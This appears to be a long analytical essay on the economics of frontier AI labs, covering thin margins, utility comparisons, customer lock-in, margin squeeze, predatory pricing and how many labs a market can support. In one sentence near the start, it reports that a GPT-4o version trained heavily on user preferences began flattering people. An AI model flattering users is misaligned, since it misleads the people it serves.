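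They also argue that user data no longer drives progress. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning in environments that their engineers build. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems and rewards, which a billion users do not supply. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise calls fears of a monopoly based on data "unjustified and overstated".

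The argument seriously weakens Narechania and Sitaraman's account of how a small lead becomes permanent. But building environments is also a fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib allow that users could matter again if models have to learn from work in the physical world, such as guiding an electrician by video.

### Ten trillion dollars of revenue at a 1% margin

Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have no market power. The world economy grows by 10% a year, from $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies automate about 6% of it, and each has revenue of $10 trillion a year. Fierce competition keeps their profit margins near 1%, like those of American grocery stores, so each makes a profit of $100 billion a year. Society gains enormously even though investors do badly.

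This is Altman's proposal taken to its limit, and it shows that huge revenue need not make the labs' owners rich. But it is unclear who pays for training in this scenario. Goldstein and Salib say prices would cover the energy and compute needed to run the models and little else. If the 1% is what remains after those costs, each company has $100 billion a year for training, salaries and profit together. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute, already average about $106 billion a year to the end of 2030. If the 1% is what remains after training as well, prices must be well above the cost of running the models.

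The scenario also conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's own argument about innovation. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation, to argue that companies innovate most when competition forces them to but still lets them profit from their innovations. Goldstein and Salib think that today's market may be close to this level of competition, because a few leaders can earn high profits until followers catch up. A permanent margin of 1% would remove most of that reward.

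They oppose price regulation even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, because a regulator would have to decide what the monopolist should produce, and leading researchers disagree about which methods will work. They prefer that many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also think a government lab would mostly displace private investment unless it pursued a goal that companies neglect. Cooperative owners would have little to share while the labs spend all their profits on research. They advise doing nothing about market power for now, but they want rules on AI's other dangers.

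That advice is reasonable while labs keep overtaking one another. It would be poor advice if progress slowed and one lab had much cheaper compute than the others, because competitors could then match its models but not its costs.

### Public ownership

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders worry about the opposite problem, that the labs will earn too little to survive. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they wrote in August 2026 that short-lived models and free competitors could leave the labs without a return. They argue that if investors reach that conclusion, the government should take over the labs because their products are useful to so many people.

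Schneier and Sanders would divide each lab in two. Research would go to institutions like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, which already manages $200 billion of research spending. Data centres would become local or regional utilities, with strict rules on how they balance customers' fees against investment needs. Public labs could publish their models, refuse advertising and stop training similar rival models. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

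The case for avoiding duplicate training is a natural monopoly argument, and the same objection about innovation applies to it. A single public programme would save money only if it chose the right methods. It would also have trouble keeping staff, because Schneier and Sanders want pay in line with the civil service, while Meta has reportedly offered engineers packages worth $100 million.

Several readers who commented on the essay did not trust the current American government to run AI for the public good, and one feared that it would use the labs for authoritarian control. Another pointed to a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion and said that if the labs failed, private buyers would buy what was left of them. One commenter replied that this distrust is peculiarly American and that other countries run public enterprises well.

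The essay's own premises also weaken its conclusion. If competitors give away models that are nearly as good, the government could run those on public computers without buying a lab. The case for keeping the labs in business is stronger if they produce something that open-weight developers cannot, but then customers should be willing to pay for it. Investors also have not rejected Anthropic so far. The Associated Press called its public offering in November 2026 the biggest ever.

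### The duties a lab has accepted

OpenAI's clearest utility-like commitment is its promise to pay the power costs of its future American campuses, which gives its customers no rights.

A regulated power company has to connect anyone in its area who will pay, publish its prices and get approval before it raises them. The proposal Altman described to Collison includes none of these duties. Labs still decide whom to serve and on what terms, and they can cut a subscription's usage limit without outside approval, as OpenAI has done. A power company that wanted to ration electricity this way would have to justify it to its regulator.

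OpenAI's executives have shown more interest in the protection utilities get. Gizmodo quotes Altman as saying that, given AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". The company later played down the suggestion. Insull also wanted the state to make investors feel safe, but he offered to let it set his prices in return.

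## Whether a lab can stay out of its customers' businesses

Power companies sold electricity to factories and rarely tried to run them. Altman told Collison that OpenAI likewise wants to supply intelligence and, unlike some other labs, leave its customers' businesses alone. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that a lab could recover its investment this way. They expect the price of model access to fall towards cost once progress slows, because the models are so alike. They argue that a lab's best way to avoid this is to expand from selling model access into products and services that customers find harder to leave.

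### What builders of infrastructure have earned

Narayanan and Kapur base part of this argument on six industries that had to invest heavily before they could sell much. In four of them (railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation), the builders ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the gains went to the businesses that used the infrastructure.

Fibre-optic cable is an extreme case. During the boom of the late 1990s, network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, while traffic that doubled every year would have grown only 128-fold. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines have disappointed investors for much longer. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a projection by the industry's trade association that airlines will earn 6.8% on their capital, while that capital costs them 8.2%.

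Cloud computing and chip manufacturing have avoided low margins. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 37% in 2024, on sales of $107.6 billion, helped by services and contracts that make it expensive for customers to leave. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, had an operating margin of about 46% that year because it has almost no competition in making the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a company with such heavy investments needs either the lock-in of a software business or something close to a monopoly. They think frontier AI will stay competitive, so labs would need lock-in.

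Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Anthropic's were even higher in the first half of 2026, so its problem is that its products become outdated quickly. A software company can sell a program for many years after paying to write it, but a lab has to replace its model within months. An application might last longer than a model, because the lab can change the model it runs on without losing the customer.

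Moving up the stack does not always work. IBM moved from hardware into services and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telecom companies tried hard to become more than "dumb pipes" and failed.

Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives regulation a larger role in explaining the thin margins. American law eventually made railways charge reasonable rates based on weight and distance rather than on what a farmer earned from the crop. The railways also could not see which farms were most profitable, and would have found farming hard to enter. When they tried to expand into related businesses, regulators stopped them. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, largely to stop them favouring their own coal mines. Power and telecom companies faced similar limits.

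The objection fits some of the history. American railways are profitable today, and Buck, in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, attributes their financial success to deregulation in the 1970s and 1980s. But many railways went bankrupt in the nineteenth century, and by Kshirsagar's own account the federal rules, the first of which Congress passed in 1887, had little effect for nearly two decades. Fibre prices fell mainly because companies had laid far too much fibre.

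Kshirsagar is mainly concerned that these limits do not apply to AI. No regulator caps the price of a token, suppliers can see from customers' requests which applications are growing, and some suppliers already sell competing applications. The point about price is the weakest, since a token, like a kilowatt-hour, costs the same whether or not the customer succeeds. Because of the other two, an AI supplier could compete with its customers much more easily than a railway could go into farming.

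### Five sources of lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur describe five ways in which AI companies could hold on to customers and charge them more.

- Embedding makes an AI system part of how a company works. An agent accumulates memory, documents, custom instructions and workflows, and a competitor's agent would start without them. Anthropic designed Claude Tag, which it launched in June 2026, to act more like a worker than a tool. If such a worker joined every team, Narayanan and Kapur warn, the company might be unable to fire it.
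- An ecosystem makes a product more useful as other companies build on it. OpenAI lets companies such as the property site Zillow offer their apps inside ChatGPT, which gives users a reason to stay there. Labs' earlier attempts at this have mostly disappointed.
- Contracts can commit a customer to several years or a minimum spend. Microsoft can also bundle its Copilot assistant with office software that a company already buys, so that the AI seems to cost nothing extra.
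- Habit works through the people who use the product. They learn how to direct one company's agent and may forget how to do the work themselves. Some also grow attached to a model's personality, and protests from such users forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.
- Pricing lets a lab collect more from customers once it has them, for example by charging for each support request that its agent resolves.

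Most of the things that make it hard for customers to leave a lab are still weak. Companies keep much of their important data in systems from Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where the labs have little access to it, and open standards could make agents easy to replace. Before signing a contract, large customers will also ask for the right to move their data.

Applications may not retain customers much better than models do. In *This is why we can't have nice things*, benn points out that applications are cheap to build and that open-source alternatives to Claude Code already exist. When Anthropic tried to remove Fable, its best model, from Claude Code's flat-rate plans, users protested, some began looking at Codex, and Anthropic gave in. benn suggests, half-jokingly, that labs will respond by making their products deliberately complicated, with opaque prices and installations that take days of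 meetings.

The value of lock-in to a lab depends on what it would cost the customer to leave. A customer will stay as long as

extra price per year < switching cost ÷ years over which the customer would save

Suppose a company could buy AI services from a rival of its current lab for $1 million a year, and the current lab spends $500,000 a year on inference to serve it. The company compares costs over three years. If it only uses the API and would spend $15,000 testing a replacement, the lab can charge at most $5,000 a year more than the rival. If leaving means rebuilding workflows and retraining staff at a cost of $600,000, the lab can charge $200,000 a year more, which raises its gross margin from 50% to 58%.

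Labs that foresee this profit will compete for it in advance. In the example, a lab could offer a new customer up to $600,000 in discounts and still break even over the three years. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". Lock-in makes a lab richer only if the initial discounts don't use up all of the later profit.

### What the labs have done

OpenAI was an application company by revenue when Altman told Collison that it should be an infrastructure provider. Narayanan and Kapur report that ChatGPT, not the API, has long accounted for most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic made no promise of neutrality, yet its API accounted for most of its revenue in early 2026.

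OpenAI has since moved further into applications. Altman told Collison that Codex was about 10% of the way to handling work other than coding, and that he expected it to improve very fast. In September OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts.

The largest step came 12 days after the Stripe conference, when OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers inside other organisations. OpenAI owns a majority of the company, which started with more than $4 billion of investment. The engineers look for where AI could create the most value, choose a few workflows with the client's managers, and then build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and tools.

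The new company agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which added about 150 engineers and other specialists. A second purchase in July brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Axios observes that AI companies are starting to do work that they used to leave to consulting firms. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in the new company, so they will share in its profits if it takes some of their business.

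Whether this breaks Altman's promise depends on the customer. A bank that lets OpenAI's engineers automate its loan office doesn't have to worry that OpenAI will open a bank, but a software company that hoped to sell the bank the same automation now competes with OpenAI. The promise is therefore believable to most companies outside the technology industry, but much less believable to companies that sell coding tools, office software or consulting.

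Anthropic has also moved into its customers' businesses, though it had not promised to stay out. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, and an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the product the biggest driver of the company's growth. Makers of rival coding tools can buy Claude models through the API, so Anthropic can be both their supplier and their competitor.

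Anthropic's discounted multi-year contracts also lock customers in, because customers cannot cancel them, Kahn reports. So far few customers are firmly committed, because in June the contracted revenue still to come was less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic also charges far less than a worker costs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000, but business users who do not code bring in less than $75 a month on average. That is under $900 a year, which is comparable to the price of office software. Narayanan and Kapur think selling digital workers could eventually give labs access to everything companies spend on labour, but they expect customers to resist digital workers more than anything else the labs sell.

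### Why the promise is hard to keep

Altman's promise presents a commitment problem. A lab gains from promising neutrality while software companies are deciding whether to build on its models, but once they depend on those models, it can gain more by competing with them. Customers who foresee this may hold back from the start, so the lab could lose sales even if it intends to keep its promise.

In an invented example, a software company sells $30 million a year of an AI tool for lawyers. It pays a lab $10 million for tokens, spends $12 million on everything else and keeps $8 million. Producing the tokens costs the lab $5 million. The lab then launches its own tool, with the same price and costs, and takes half the customers.

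| | Lab stays out | Lab takes half of the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's gross profit on tokens for the software company | $5m | $2.5m |
| Lab's profit on its own tool | $0 | $6.5m |
| Lab's total profit | $5m | $9m |
| Software company's profit | $8m | $4m |

The lab gains exactly what the software company loses, $4 million a year. What might stop it is the reaction of its other customers. Breaking the promise does not pay if

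customers who leave × token revenue from each × gross margin on tokens > profit taken from the software company

The lower a lab's margin on tokens, the less it loses when a new tool drives away customers. If the other customers are the same size and the gross margin is 50%, each departure costs the lab $5 million, so losing even one would outweigh the gain from the tool. At a gross margin of 10%, each departure costs $1 million, and the lab could lose three customers and still come out ahead.

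Two parts of Altman's proposal therefore conflict, at least if he means a thin gross margin. A lab whose gross margin is large enough to pay for training has much more to lose when a customer leaves, even if its operating margin is thin. A shortage of compute also weakens the penalty, because the lab can sell the freed capacity to someone it had been turning away.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. TechCrunch quoted Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute.

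### What could make it credible

A contract is the most direct guarantee. A lab could agree not to sell in a particular market, such as software for lawyers, but a general chatbot already answers legal questions, so the lab and its customers would argue about what the agreement covers. A promise not to use a customer's requests to plan competing products is easier to define but hard for an outsider to check. OpenAI's announcement gives customers some reason to ask for that promise. OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and the company lists a "broad view of where AI can create value" among the advantages.

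Portability protects customers without anyone having to define a market. If customers can take their agents' memory, documents and workflows to another lab, they can leave if the promise is broken. Narayanan and Kapur want governments to consider portability standards before lock-in makes change difficult. Altman gave low switching costs as a reason for thin margins. They are also the best support for his promise, but every workflow that OpenAI's engineers build around its models could weaken that support by making it harder to switch.

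A lab could also separate its businesses, so that its applications had to buy models on the same terms as everyone else. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the American railways, calling non-discriminatory access to essential infrastructure "a precondition of competition". OpenAI set up the Deployment Company as a standalone unit, but says the unit will operate as an extension of OpenAI and that its engineers can build for future capabilities. Outside developers would want separation to remove this advantage.

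Reputation may restrain OpenAI where nothing else does. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* (Stratechery, October 2025), Altman said that ChatGPT could have shown Zillow's listings in its own display, which might have been slightly better for users but "terrible for the partners". Instead, Zillow's app takes over the screen and users link their Zillow accounts to it. OpenAI gave up some control, which counts in its favour. But it also needed partners because its earlier plugins had failed, and it could change the design once those partners depend on ChatGPT for customers.

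### Margin squeeze

A lab can also drive a customer out of a market while continuing to supply it. In a margin squeeze, a supplier charges rivals so much for an input, compared with the price of its own finished product, that an equally efficient rival cannot make a profit. For a lab, this happens when

price of its application < API price of the tokens used + other costs of running the application

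Suppose the tokens a programmer uses in a month cost a lab $60 to produce and sell for $300 through its API. The lab offers its own coding tool for $200 a month, and a rival that buys tokens through the API tries to match that price.

| | Lab's tool | Rival's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the programmer | $200 | $200 |
| Tokens | $60 | $300 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 |
| Profit or loss | $120 | −$120 |

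Claude Code's subscriptions raise this question because, as benn notes, the usage they allow would cost far more at the API's list price. This price gap does not prove a squeeze. If the average programmer used only a quarter of the allowance, the rival would spend $75 on tokens and make a profit of $105, losing money only on heavy users. The rival could also switch to another lab or an open-weight model. And Anthropic has a reason to keep its subscriptions cheap that is unrelated to excluding its API customers, since many subscribers would otherwise move to Codex.

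The law on squeezing competitors' margins differs between Europe and the United States. The European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom in 2003 for charging competitors more for access to its telephone lines than it charged its own retail customers, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2010. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals does not break the law merely by squeezing their margins. An American lab therefore has a good deal of freedom at home in what it charges customers it competes with.

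A thin gross margin on the API would protect rivals better than either court. At a gross margin of 5%, the tokens in the example would sell for about $63, and the rival's total cost would be $83 against the lab's $80. The lab could price only $3 below the rival's cost without losing money. But those API sales would pay for almost no training, so the lab would have to earn that money elsewhere, most likely from its own applications.

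### Whether labs will let their APIs decay

Besides charging a lower price, a lab can favour an application by giving it the best model first. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that labs will do this and that their API businesses will decay as a result.

Lambert argues that coding agents make people so much more productive that they will keep paying for the best one available. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month. Labs can improve these products by designing the model, its tools and its serving systems together. Selling API access uses the same limited supply of tokens for less profitable work and lets competitors train cheaper models on the output. Lambert therefore expects labs to release their best models in their own products first and through their APIs later. Companies that need cheap AI for narrow tasks will turn to open-weight models, which many competing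 firms will host at commodity prices. The effects should be clear in five to ten years.

Limited supply gives a lab a reason to favor its own application over API customers only while compute is short. Suppose a unit of compute costs the lab $15 and earns $50 in its application or $30 through the API. During a shortage, the lab should use every unit it can in the application. Once it can buy more compute at $15, each unit it uses for the API adds $15 of profit. Supply would then no longer be a reason to turn API customers away, but the risk that competitors will copy its models would remain.

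A fairly short delay in getting new models would hurt API customers. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within twelve weeks, so a developer who received each model twelve weeks late would be selling one that many users had already left. But API access showed little sign of decay in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic sold their new flagship models through their APIs and cut the prices. Narayanan and Kapur, who expect labs to move up the stack, call Lambert's prediction sharper than their own.

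### The case for staying neutral

TSMC is the best argument for a neutral lab. It makes chips but sells none of its own design, so rivals Nvidia and AMD can both trust it with their plans. Samsung and Intel also make chips for other companies, but they sell their own too, which gives some customers a reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapur attribute TSMC's margin to its near-monopoly, but its neutrality probably helped it win the customers who paid for its lead.

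A lab could benefit similarly from staying out of its customers' businesses. It cannot build a good product for every industry, and each industry it enters gives customers in others a reason to wonder whether theirs will be next. Altman's favourite comparison for AI is the transistor, which ended up in nearly every product without its makers running the companies that used it. Staying out of applications would also let a lab avoid competing with Microsoft and Google, which already have contracts with most large companies and can add AI to software those companies use every day.

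Some businesses would be hard for a lab to take over. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that where users control their own data, as machine-tool makers do, labs will struggle to benefit from what AI learns from it. A lab could still earn more from such customers without competing with them. benn suggests that labs sell their newest models directly, let customers adapt the previous ones, and charge for help adapting them.

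TSMC can convincingly promise not to compete with its customers because it sells no chips of its own. OpenAI has ChatGPT and Codex, and it is unlikely to give them up. It could instead credibly offer outside developers the same models as its own products, on the same day and at the same price, with an outside auditor to check.

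## What low prices do to rivals and to the number of labs

A lab that doesn't compete with its customers still competes with other labs, and its prices affect how many of them survive. If low prices leave less money across the market to pay for training, the market can support fewer labs.

### How many labs a market can support

Suppose customers spend S dollars a year on AI models whatever the price, which is what a price elasticity of one means. If n equal labs compete in the way Cournot described, each has a gross margin of 1/n. Each lab takes in S/n, so its gross profit is

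(S ÷ n) × (1 ÷ n) = S ÷ n²

New labs enter as long as this covers F, the yearly fixed cost of staying at the frontier. Entry stops when S ÷ n² = F, so

n = √(S ÷ F)

rounded down to a whole number. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton. The table applies it to three invented markets.

| Market revenue | Fixed cost per lab | √(S ÷ F) | Labs | Gross margin | Operating margin |
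|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $30bn | 3.2 | 3 | 33% | 3.3% |
| $1,200bn | $30bn | 6.3 | 6 | 17% | 1.7% |
| $1,200bn | $120bn | 3.2 | 3 | 33% | 3.3% |

In the first market, each of the three labs has a gross profit of $33.3 billion and keeps $3.3 billion after fixed costs. A fourth lab would reduce each lab's gross profit to $18.8 billion, and all four would lose money. A market four times as large supports only twice as many labs, because adding labs also lowers prices. If training costs rise fourfold too, the market again supports only three labs.

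Operating margins are thin in every row, although no lab has chosen a low-margin strategy. New labs keep entering until little profit is left.

The formula assumes one particular kind of competition. More generally, if all labs have a gross margin of g, then

largest number of labs = g × S ÷ F

If each lab has fixed costs of $30 billion, the $300 billion market can support five labs at a gross margin of 50%, two at 20% and one at 10%. At 5%, the market yields $15 billion of gross profit, which covers only half of one lab's fixed costs.

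The first of Sutton's two results is that tougher price competition leads to fewer firms. By "toughness" he meant how far prices fall for a given number of competitors. In the extreme case, Bertrand's price war, two identical labs would both lose their entire fixed cost, so the second never enters and the first can charge the monopoly price. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) shows that the relationship holds across many models of competition.

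In the 1950s the British government abolished price-fixing cartels, and firms had to start competing on price. *Price competition and market structure* follows manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1977 and finds that tougher price competition raised concentration, including in industries that spent heavily on research. Moving from a cartel to open competition is a bigger change than any lab's price cut, but the direction of the effect supports Sutton.

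### When research spending grows with the market

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that training costs rise as fast as revenue. Sutton's second result explains why they might. In some industries technology fixes the cost of entry, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, while in others firms decide how much to spend on research or advertising to win customers from each other. In the second kind of industry, a larger market makes winning customers more valuable, so firms spend more, and the market may not have room for additional firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, Sutton (2007) tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

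Polo illustrates the result with a simple model of advertising by the economist Richard Schmalensee, which works equally well for research. Let A be a lab's research spending and γ a measure of how strongly customers move towards labs that spend more. A lab's share of the market is

share = A^γ ÷ (the sum of A^γ over all labs)

If G is the gross profit of the whole industry, each of n equal labs earns G ÷ n before research. Each does best by spending

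A = γ × G × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Both amounts grow in proportion to G, so a larger market does not make the cost of research easier to cover. If γ is above one, the number of labs cannot exceed γ ÷ (γ − 1). At γ = 1.4 the limit is 3.5, so at most three labs can survive.

| | Smaller market | Market ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Industry gross profit | $50bn | $500bn |
| With three labs: gross profit each | $16.7bn | $166.7bn |
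| With three labs: research each | $15.6bn | $155.6bn |
| With four labs: gross profit each | $12.5bn | $125.0bn |
| With four labs: research each | $13.1bn | $131.3bn |

Four labs would lose money in both markets, and ten times as much in the larger one.

Nobody has measured γ for AI labs, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that a model about a year ahead of another has roughly fifteen times its market share at the same price, which suggests that research wins many customers. But *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that each additional dollar spent on training was producing less advantage over open-weight models. If that continues, γ will fall and a growing market will have room for more labs. The limit is eleven labs at γ = 1.1, and there is no limit if γ is one or below.

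Schmalensee's model also qualifies Sutton's first result. In the model, if low prices halve the industry's gross profit, each lab halves its research spending and the number of labs stays about the same. So thin margins could mean less research rather than fewer labs. How far this happens depends on how much research a lab can cut and still have a model worth selling. The British evidence suggests that firms cannot fully offset lower profits by cutting research, since concentration rose even in research-intensive industries.

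Customers can gain from having fewer labs if quality rises enough. In Sutton's model, n labs charge n ÷ (n − 1) times marginal cost, so going from three labs to two raises the price from 1.5 to 2 times marginal cost, an increase of a third. Ford and Stern measure customers' welfare by quality divided by price, so by their measure customers gain if quality rises by more than a third. Quality rises by more than that in their simulation, and customers keep gaining as the market becomes larger and more concentrated. However, the simulation uses a single set of invented values, and a company that needs AI only to sort emails would pay the higher price without much benefit from the better model.

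### Korinek and Vipra on concentration in AI

The economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra have studied these forces in AI. The first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at a time when GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. The later version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), described fierce competition. By then, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and users in blind comparisons could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. Prices seemed barely to cover the cost of inference, which Korinek and Vipra considered close to Bertrand competition.

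Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might become concentrated, because the cost of a frontier model was rising quickly. Spending on compute for the largest training runs had grown about threefold a year. Revenue has to grow as fast as fixed costs to support the same number of labs under the square-root formula. If fixed costs triple and revenue only doubles, the number of labs falls by about 18%. Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear whether revenue or fixed costs would grow faster.

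Anthropic's accounts suggest that its revenue has been growing faster than its compute spending, though the gap may be closing. Revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Some of that revenue came from rivals' customers, so the market as a whole grew more slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 47%. At that rate it would grow 4.7-fold over a year, not much faster than compute spending.

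Korinek and Vipra worry most that the market could "tip", as many digital platform markets did. Competing platforms lost money for years until most gave up, and the survivors then charged monopoly prices. Network effects, which helped platform markets tip, are much weaker in AI. But a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, so the leader could pull further and further ahead if progress does not become too difficult.

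Some labs have already stopped competing to build frontier models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the growing cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals. But Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still catch up.

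The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the same market highly concentrated, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a market with few labs can still be fiercely competitive. But the comparison with Bertrand competition no longer fits Anthropic, whose gross margin has since risen to 85% while its main rivals have stayed in the market.

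### Three reasons for a low price

A lab may charge little because its costs are low, because it wants to keep newcomers out or because it wants to drive out existing rivals, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

Lower costs are the least worrying reason for low prices. A lab with cheaper inference can undercut a rival and still keep a margin. The rival may well fail, but customers pay less, and the price can stay low as long as the cost does.

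Limit pricing means setting a price just low enough that a newcomer could not make a profit. Polo describes hit-and-run entry, in which a newcomer undercuts the established firm for a short time and then leaves. The price the established firm can charge depends on how much of its investment the newcomer would recover on leaving. Suppose a model costs $12 billion to train, is useful for four quarters and could serve 30 quadrillion tokens a quarter, with inference costing $0.30 per million tokens.

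- If the newcomer can leave after one quarter and recover the other $9 billion, it only has to earn $3 billion. The established lab can then charge no more than $0.40 per million tokens, its own average cost.
- If the newcomer recovers nothing, it has to earn the whole $12 billion in that quarter. The established lab can charge up to $0.70.

A trained model with no customers is worth very little, but its owner can rent out the data centre, as SpaceX has done. A shortage of compute makes entry less risky because data centres rent for more. If there were a glut, newcomers who failed would recover less, so established labs could charge more without attracting new rivals.

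A permanently low price could also unintentionally keep newcomers out. The lab in the earlier example, with a $10 billion training bill, breaks even at $0.40 per million tokens if it sells 100 quadrillion tokens, but a newcomer with the same costs and a tenth of the sales would have to charge $1.30.

Predatory pricing means accepting losses to drive out rivals, then raising the price. The economist John McGee objected in 1958 that this rarely makes sense, because a firm that takes its rivals' customers sells more and so loses more than they do. Since the 1980s, economists have found circumstances in which it can work. *Predatory Pricing: Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* discusses two that could apply to AI.

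- A rival may depend on investors who judge it by its results. A price war makes those results look bad, and the investors stop paying for its research even if the company is well run.
- A firm that has fought one newcomer may gain a reputation that discourages others.

The first is close to what MBI Deep Dives fears for Anthropic.

### The legal test for predation

American law makes predatory pricing hard to prove. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the seller priced below "an appropriate measure" of its costs and had a "dangerous probability" of recouping its losses later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department withdrew the following year, describes how lower courts have since disagreed about which costs count.

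The disagreement matters a lot for AI because so much of a lab's spending is on training. In the last example, the lab's average variable cost, which covers inference, is $0.30 per million tokens. Its average total cost, which also includes training, is $0.40.

- A price above $0.40 is lawful.
- A price between $0.30 and $0.40 is probably safe in the federal Tenth Circuit, which rejected measures equivalent to average total cost in a case against American Airlines. The Sixth Circuit would let a rival try to prove that the price was predatory.
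- A price below $0.30 probably meets the first part of the test, and the rival still has to show likely recoupment.

If the test for below-cost pricing counts only inference costs, labs can cut prices deeply and still pass. Anthropic could have cut its average price by 85% in the first half of 2026 and still covered what it spent on serving customers. With the same usage, its operating loss would have risen from $0.7 billion to about $14.6 billion. Rivals with similar costs could not have matched that price for long.

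A rival could argue that training is not a fixed cost, because a lab has to replace its model within months and could save the money by not training the next one. Training looks fixed over a week but avoidable over a year, so a court would have to choose the period over which to assess costs. It would also have to divide the cost of one model among the products that use it, such as a chatbot, a coding tool and an API.

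Recoupment may be even harder to prove. If a lab loses $10 billion a year for two years and its capital costs 9%, it needs about $8.3 billion of extra profit in each of the next three years to recover its losses. Open-weight models make this difficult because other companies can keep selling them even if a price war bankrupts their developer. That competition would weaken over time, since nobody would be training successors.

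A lab that kept its margins low forever would never recoup anything, so it could not be guilty of predation under this test even if all its rivals failed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says in its guidance that successful predation is rare and that courts have been sceptical of such claims.

### Who can afford a long price war

Independent labs are the most exposed, because nearly all their revenue comes from AI. If Anthropic halved its prices at the third quarter's level of usage, it would lose about $34 billion of revenue a year. Its commitments for the coming year are also about $31 billion higher than its recent yearly spending on compute. Together, these would use up its $146.6 billion of available funds in a little over two years, unless cheaper tokens brought in many more customers. OpenAI started from a weaker position. *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, March 2026) cited a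 projection that OpenAI would use up $14 billion of cash in 2026, up from $8 billion to $9 billion in 2025.

The hyperscalers have other income. In *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, Joshi (2026) argues that as models become interchangeable, the advantage moves to companies with the cheapest capital and the fullest data centres. In the latest quarter he cites, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in $42.2 billion, $39.3 billion and $24.8 billion respectively. All three can use the same data centres for their own models and for paying customers. But their resources are also limited. They and Meta planned to invest $745 billion in 2026, and Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative for the first time since it went public.

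Hyperscalers can also bundle a model with products that customers already buy. Suppose an office suite earns $15 of gross profit per worker each month and an AI assistant costs $3 to run. Including the assistant for free leaves $12. Giving it away is still more profitable if more than a fifth of customers would otherwise switch to a competitor's suite. A lab that sells only the assistant has no suite profits to protect and has to charge at least $3 to cover its costs.

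In the 1990s, Microsoft bundled its Internet Explorer browser with Windows, and Netscape, which had sold the leading browser, lost its market. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, think competition in AI is more fluid, partly because innovation is continuous and skilled staff can move between companies. A lab with a clearly better assistant could still persuade customers to pay for it separately. Google has also competed directly on price, cutting its entry-level AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars*.

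However, hyperscalers can also lose when independent labs suffer. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that a price war threatens the labs' ability to pay for computing capacity. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion, more than two and a half times their cloud revenue in that quarter. Google has also helped arrange $200 billion of financing for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Driving Anthropic out of business could cost Google more than it would gain from Anthropic's customers.

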